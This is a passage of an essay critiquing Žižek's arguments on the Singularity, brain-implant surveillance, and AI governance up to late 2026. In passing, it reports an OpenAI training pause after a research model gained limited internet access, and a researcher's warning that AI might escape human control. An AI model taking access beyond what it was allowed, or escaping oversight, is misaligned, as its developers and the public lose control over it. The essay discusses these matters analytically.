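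This is conjecture, and the reasoning is circular. An absence can be painful only if someone is there to feel it, so Žižek can't use that pain to prove that someone is there. He considers the simpler possibility that people would lose the unconscious on entering the Singularity and notice nothing, but rejects it only by asserting that the loss would "continue to echo". By the 2026 Munich talk, he had dropped the idea that the subject would survive full immersion.

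### The zoo and the Garden of Eden

Žižek believes that excitement about the Singularity hides a cynical calculation that humans had better join the winning side, because the intelligence they have created will reduce them to apes in a zoo. Enthusiasts present this as redemption from the biblical Fall, which in Žižek's reading made people mortal and sexual. It is an ideological fantasy in Žižek's sense, because it makes a choice driven by fear look like a gift. He compares the promise of the Singularity to that of the serpent in Genesis, who also offered immortality and superior knowledge. He thinks the promoters are dangerous because they aren't lying.

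But Kurzweil is open about the calculation. His 2005 book includes a dialogue in which Molly, a woman from 2004, hears that future machines will revere their biological ancestors. She replies that she will be their "revered pet", which is not what she had in mind, and she expects a lot of pressure to "go over to the other side". Musk, too, openly offered his implants as an answer to the threat from AI. Žižek could respond that people often see through an ideology and act on it anyway, a view he has held since the 1980s. That may be true, but it makes the charge very hard to disprove, because both silence and frankness would support it.

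The charge that the Singularity is a story of redemption has better support. Kurzweil calls the last epoch of his cosmic history "The Universe Wakes Up" and describes evolution as a spiritual process that moves ever closer to God. But he isn't hoping for redemption from sex, since he lists sexual desire among the abilities he would hate to lose with age.

Žižek's account of the Fall more closely fits an earlier movement, the "biocosmism" of the Soviet Union in the 1920s. In *Sexuality in the Posthuman Age*, Žižek (2016) describes it as a forerunner of tech-gnosis, the belief that technology will free people from the body, as some religious traditions promised that knowledge would. The biocosmists wanted to rebuild human beings biologically after the political revolution. The New Man would reproduce without sex and experience pain as information, like the reading on a gauge. Žižek links this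 to the philosopher Nicolas Malebranche, for whom the Fall occurred when the sight of Eve's naked body affected Adam directly.

Žižek makes the Soviet utopian movement look larger and more uniform than his evidence allows. He counts hundreds of thousands of followers, but they include people in art, architecture, psychology and teaching. He also names Leon Trotsky as a leading advocate, yet the passage he quotes from Trotsky is about producing an "improved version" of man and doesn't mention abolishing sex or death. The movement's ideas do resemble Kurzweil's, but Žižek doesn't show that Silicon Valley took anything from the Soviet utopians.

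Sarosiek calls Kurzweil's vision a "secular eschatology", a doctrine of the last days without God, and says that Kurzweil's law of accelerating progress has become an article of faith. Even a close resemblance to religion would not make the forecast false, since people prayed for cures long before doctors found them. But the resemblance is a reason for caution, because most people want to escape death and may believe a promise of escape on thin evidence. The promise's popularity is therefore little indication of whether it is true.

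Kurzweil's past predictions are better evidence. In the questions and answers about his 2005 book, he expected biotechnology to peak in the 2010s, when people would be able to overcome most major diseases and slow ageing dramatically, but this didn't happen. He also expected nanotechnology to mature in the 2020s, and he now expects medical nanorobots in the 2030s. His predictions about AI have been much more accurate, but the promise of a longer life also depends on medicine.

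## Who would control the wired brain

Less of Kurzweil's forecast has to come true for Žižek's political argument to hold than for his argument about mortality. In the political argument, Žižek starts from monitoring that already exists and asks what would change if it reached into the brain.

### Fichte's police and Hegel's objection

The subtitle of *The Digital Police State*, "Fichte's revenge on Hegel", refers to a quarrel between two German philosophers. J. G. Fichte designed a state whose police "know fairly well where each one is at every hour of the day". Citizens would carry identity cards with their pictures, and only the authorities would have the paper for bills of exchange, which would make the bills very hard to forge. Fichte wanted to prevent crimes rather than punish them. The police would notice the unusual activity that comes before a crime, and in the end their rules would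 make it physically impossible to break the law.

Hegel replied in 1801 that every citizen of the state Fichte imagined would keep "at least another half dozen busy with supervision", and that the supervisors would need supervisors in turn, without end. Žižek points out that this joke no longer works, because digital networks record what people do, read and think. He says the control Fichte imagined is "largely already a fact".

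That answers Hegel's practical objection but not his main one, which Žižek also quotes. In fragments on the German constitution from 1802–03, Hegel wrote that a government should demand only what it needs to organise and maintain its authority, and leave everything else to the citizens "regardless of utility", because their freedom is "inherently sacred". This argument matters more when monitoring is cheap, since the cost of supervision no longer protects anyone.

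### Control that people experience as freedom

Fichte's citizens would have known that the police were watching them. Žižek considers today's control more dangerous because people don't feel it as a limit. People in insecure work are told that they can reinvent themselves, and those who lose universal healthcare are told that they are now free to choose a provider. People feel freest when they browse the internet, which is also when they reveal most about themselves. Here Žižek borrows from Shoshana Zuboff, whose term "surveillance capitalism" describes companies that offer free services, record how people use them and sell predictions of what they will do next.

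The internet is a better example than healthcare. Patients who have to shop for insurance often know what they have lost and resent the talk of choice. But people who browse the internet really do choose what to read, and companies learn about them from the record of those choices, so they would learn much less if their users were less free.

Žižek asks what mechanism would decide which experiences people with linked brains share, and who would control it. He doesn't expect users to control it, since he rejects Musk's assurance that nothing would leave a person's mind without consent. He concludes that simply being able to isolate oneself from the Singularity would be "a new form of freedom and power". He doesn't explain where the power would come from, but presumably people who could isolate themselves would know what others were thinking without exposing their own thoughts.

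But disconnection helps only people who can manage without the connection. The head of a company can ignore messages because the staff will answer them, while a job applicant without a phone may miss an interview. Casey Harrell, who works full time with his speech implant, would lose his synthetic voice if somebody switched the implant off. A patient like him has to fear disconnection as well as surveillance, so the greater power belongs to whoever can decide whether other people are connected.

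### Harari's upgraded elite

Žižek takes his account of who might hold this power from Yuval Noah Harari's *Homo Deus* (2015). Harari predicts that a "small and privileged elite of upgraded humans" will keep making many of the world's most important decisions, while everyone else becomes an inferior caste ruled by both the elite and its algorithms. Žižek calls this the most realistic of Harari's scenarios but doubts that the elite would be in charge. To be superhuman, its members would have to undergo the same genetic and digital manipulation they used on others. He asks how far they could control the machines "that control them".

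Žižek thinks digital networks have made Hegel's endless chain of supervisors unnecessary, but someone still has to supervise the networks. A few engineers can oversee a system that monitors millions of people. The chain is therefore much shorter than Hegel imagined, but it still has no natural end, because the engineers need supervisors too.

Harari also expects elections to become obsolete, because Google will represent people's political opinions better than they can themselves. Žižek first makes a case for this. A demagogue can easily seduce a voter, whereas a machine would have a record of the voter's past frustrations and could detect when a passing enthusiasm contradicted their other views. It would only have to be better than people on average. Žižek then asks whether a machine without awareness could judge what to ignore. A simpler objection is that elections let people remove a government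 as well as say what they want, and voters could hardly trust a machine run by the government or its suppliers to remove it for them.

Žižek returned to Harari on August 29, 2026, in the newsletter post *Harari's 2030s: A New Age of Repressive Desublimation*. The title borrows Herbert Marcuse's term for pleasures that a society permits because they keep people obedient. Žižek accepts Harari's premise that humanity as we knew it, which began when Stone Age tribes started to use language, is ending. Harari thinks AI has turned language from a human tool into an independent agent. Žižek asks whether a language without subjects would still work as language.

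Žižek isn't surprised that AI might know people better than they know themselves, since no one with an unconscious fully knows themselves. He locates human freedom in Freud's death drive, which he describes here as "the choice of nothing". But he leaves open how far AI has subjectivity, a death drive or an unconscious. Three months earlier, in Munich, he had denied that a chatbot could be a subject.

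The post also takes up Harari's claim that technology is blurring the line between reality and fiction. In the Spanish version, *La década de 2030 según Harari* (2026), Žižek contrasts a painted backdrop on a film set with technology that acts directly on the nerves. The backdrop is a real object that people can see, whereas someone whose nerves were manipulated would see things that didn't exist outside their mind. Whoever controlled such a device could change a person's experience as well as record it. The Neuralink implants for speech and cursor control can't change experience in this way.

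### Post-human capitalism

Žižek expects the transition to post-humanity to happen under private ownership. In his essay for The Philosophical Salon, he argues that when billionaires like Musk predict the end of capitalism "as we know it", they mean the end of human capitalism. In his view, they want post-humanity to arrive within the existing system of ownership and profit. He thinks they find it easier to imagine new human beings than a new economy, which reverses the usual assumption that capitalism is a passing stage of history and human nature is more lasting.

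He then asks how such a system would exploit people. In Marx's account, workers create more value than they receive, and Žižek suggests that people in the Singularity would supply enjoyment in a similar way. His example is *The Matrix*, in which machines keep humans in tanks and use them as batteries. Machines could easily find a better source of energy, so Žižek concludes that they must be living off human enjoyment. The more enjoyment people provide, the further they fall into debt. Debt also keeps them apart, because each person is responsible for their own debt and no longer feels part of a class.

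It is hard to see how a company could make money from enjoyment as such. The argument is more plausible if we replace enjoyment with attention and data, which companies do sell, but then it adds little to Zuboff's. The point about debt doesn't depend on the psychoanalysis. Someone who kept part of their memory on a company's servers might have to pay for it for life and find it very hard to move to a competitor.

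### The letter of 2023

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with dangerous technologies, published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. Thousands signed it, including Musk. Žižek responded with *The Post-Human Desert*, which The Jordan Times (2023) ran on April 9. He asks who would "stand for humanity" during the pause, and doubts that a worldwide debate is possible while laboratories in China, India and Russia continue their work, perhaps in secret. He argues that the owners of AI are frightened because they can no longer control it, and that they want a deal between governments and technology companies that leaves power with those who already hold it.

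The letter doesn't fit this account well. It says that decisions about AI "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders", and calls for new regulators, independent audits and liability for the harm AI causes. It also says governments should impose a pause if the laboratories don't agree to one quickly. Its signatories included academics such as the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, but not the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

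Žižek's account fits Musk better. Musk had registered his AI company, xAI, on March 9, about two weeks before the letter appeared, and he announced it in July. A pause would have held back the leading companies while he built a rival. That doesn't prove he signed for this reason, since he had warned about AI for years. He may have wanted a pause but prepared to compete in case there wasn't one. Newspapers didn't report the registration until after Žižek's column, so Žižek had guessed at a conflict of interest before the evidence for it came out.

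In May 2023, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked US senators to create an agency that would license powerful AI models. This is close to the deal Žižek had described, although Altman proposed it at a public hearing.

Žižek's own forecast in the column is less convincing. He writes that AI points to "the end of capitalism as we know it", because AI systems that reproduce themselves will need less and less human input. The alternatives he sees are "a new form of communism and uncontrollable chaos". But he had already argued that capitalism might survive the transition to post-humanity, and the column doesn't explain why it no longer could. In Marx's theory, profit comes from human labour, so an economy without workers could not be capitalist. But some people could still own the machines and charge everyone else to use them.

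### Whether engineers want to lose control

In the column, Žižek turns from the owners to the engineers, drawing on the French philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy. Dupuy thinks the new technologies aim at "non-mastery". In his view, many critics of technology miss this when they say that the old dream of mastering nature has gone wrong and that people must learn to master their own tools. He says the engineer of tomorrow will choose to be in the position of the sorcerer's apprentice, who sets off magic that he can't stop. Žižek finds this attitude in AI research, where the thrill lies in seeing what unplanned abilities a model will acquire.

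This is a good description of how developers work. They train a model on enormous amounts of data and often learn only afterwards what it can do. But they can accept surprises without wanting them, and a company that sells AI to hospitals has good reason to prefer a predictable model. The 2023 letter criticised the race towards "unpredictable black-box models with emergent capabilities", so its signatories shared the worry that Žižek takes from Dupuy. In September 2026, OpenAI stopped training its most capable models after one of its research models gained limited internet access. The company had risked such a surprise, but its reaction suggests it hadn't hoped for one.

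### Rivalry and the prisoner's dilemma

In 2026, Žižek put more weight on rivalry. His essay for the Polish magazine Krytyka Polityczna, *Płoną pożary, których nie da się ugasić* (2026), compares today's crises to wildfires so hot that they create their own storms. He argues that in a world of rivalry and suspicion, nobody can escape the prisoner's dilemma and no great crisis can be contained. In this dilemma, each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but if both betray, both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. In *Why Containment Is Not Enough*, he describes how suspicion can defeat restraint in war. One side may consider its attack limited, while the other sees a red line crossed and responds with nuclear weapons.

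Žižek connects the dilemma to AI in *Will AI Murder Us All?*, his New Polity review of Aakash Singh Rathore's book of the same title. Both men blame capitalism, because the pursuit of profit teaches people to distrust one another. Žižek adds that people under capitalism aren't even properly selfish, since they will accept a small loss if their opponent loses more.

This addition changes the problem more than Žižek notices. Suppose two AI companies each gain 3 if both go slowly and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gains 4 and its rival gets nothing. Each does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both end up with 1 instead of 3. Selfish companies would therefore welcome a regulator who made them both slow down, but companies that cared only about beating each other would not, because they are tied whether both go slowly or both race.

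Žižek also says that envy is part of human desire and appears in left-wing projects of equality. If he is right, abolishing capitalism would not end the dilemma. The nuclear arms race had a communist state on one side. A communist world would still need someone to verify and enforce agreements between rivals.

### Who made the decisions in 2026

Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) describes how the US government gained influence over the release of AI models. An executive order in June called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before release. On June 12, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two best models, which became available again on July 1. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at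 the government's request. In November, The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that officials would not disclose details.

The secrecy supports Žižek's prediction that governments and companies would settle such matters without public debate. The action against Anthropic doesn't fit his idea of a deal that protects the owners, because the government overruled one of them.

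The companies themselves decided on the pauses. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says the company's September pause lasted until October 1. Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, announced in late November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company would delay initial training of its next model by at least six weeks.

These decisions count only slightly against Žižek's claim that nobody can escape the prisoner's dilemma. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (December 2026), forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that Anthropic's training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. A company can accept a delay that short and stay in the race.

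*Prazne obljube pogube* (2026), an article in the Slovenian weekly *Mladina*, revives the suspicion about motives, arguing that proposals to slow AI down don't come from the altruism of technology magnates. It appeared after the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic to warn the public that AI systems might escape human control. Whatever the magnates want, Coxon isn't protecting his employer's owners, since he gave up his job to criticise the company.

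Brain implants are under firmer public control, since Neuralink needs the Food and Drug Administration's permission. But the agency mainly judges whether a device is safe and works, which doesn't settle who may keep its recordings or what they may do with them.

### The missing programme

Žižek says little about what anyone should do. In *Žižek Is Making Sense, and That's a Problem* (2026), Vlad Vexler complains that Žižek's radicalism was too often "vacuous", though he finds the recent commentary more incisive. On AI, Žižek comes closest to answering this complaint in *Soluciones, sí, pero ¿cómo llegamos a ellas?* (2026), whose title means "Solutions, yes, but how do we get to them?" He writes that technology executives now demand global control of AI, but that no institution could impose it and nobody seriously discusses how to build one, or who would be legally liable for serious harm.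 The subtitle of the French version, *Solutions* (2026), calls it a paradox that people will have to mobilise as never before to slow down.

Žižek is right that rules are useless without someone to enforce them. But the Commerce Department, without help from any global institution, made Anthropic withdraw two models, so governments can do more than he suggests. He is also wrong about liability, which the letter he dismissed in 2023 asked for.

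He leaves "communism" almost as vague. He is somewhat more specific in the 2019 article, where he calls the internet "our most important commons" and the fight to control it the struggle of our time. In this fight he opposes both companies like Google and state agencies like the NSA, so he can't simply want the state to take over. He also doesn't trust communities to police themselves, because society is divided and a people's militia would represent one part of it against another. He seems to need a public authority that stands apart from society but doesn't spy on it, which is close to the limited state that Hegel defended against Fichte.

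In a note to the Philosophical Salon essay, Žižek gives up the "utopian" idea of communism as a society that fully masters its own destiny. He expects it to have tensions that "we cannot even properly imagine today". This candid view gives readers little reason to choose communism. He could be more specific without becoming less radical. In an interview with Kaja Puto, *We need a bigger crisis to change anything* (2026), he says that those in power now treat even moderate social democratic demands as a mortal threat. If so, even a modest law on who owns brain data would seriously challenge them.

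A political philosopher could also object that Žižek adds little to existing theories of liberty. In *Republicanism* (1997), Philip Pettit argues that people are unfree whenever someone else can interfere with them at will, even if nobody does and they feel free. This already covers a person whom others could steer through an implant. It also suggests a remedy, making those who hold such power answer to the people under it. Žižek does add an explanation of why people might never demand this accountability. Pettit relies on citizens to challenge the powerful, and they can't challenge a connection that they don't know about or that they experience as their own freedom.
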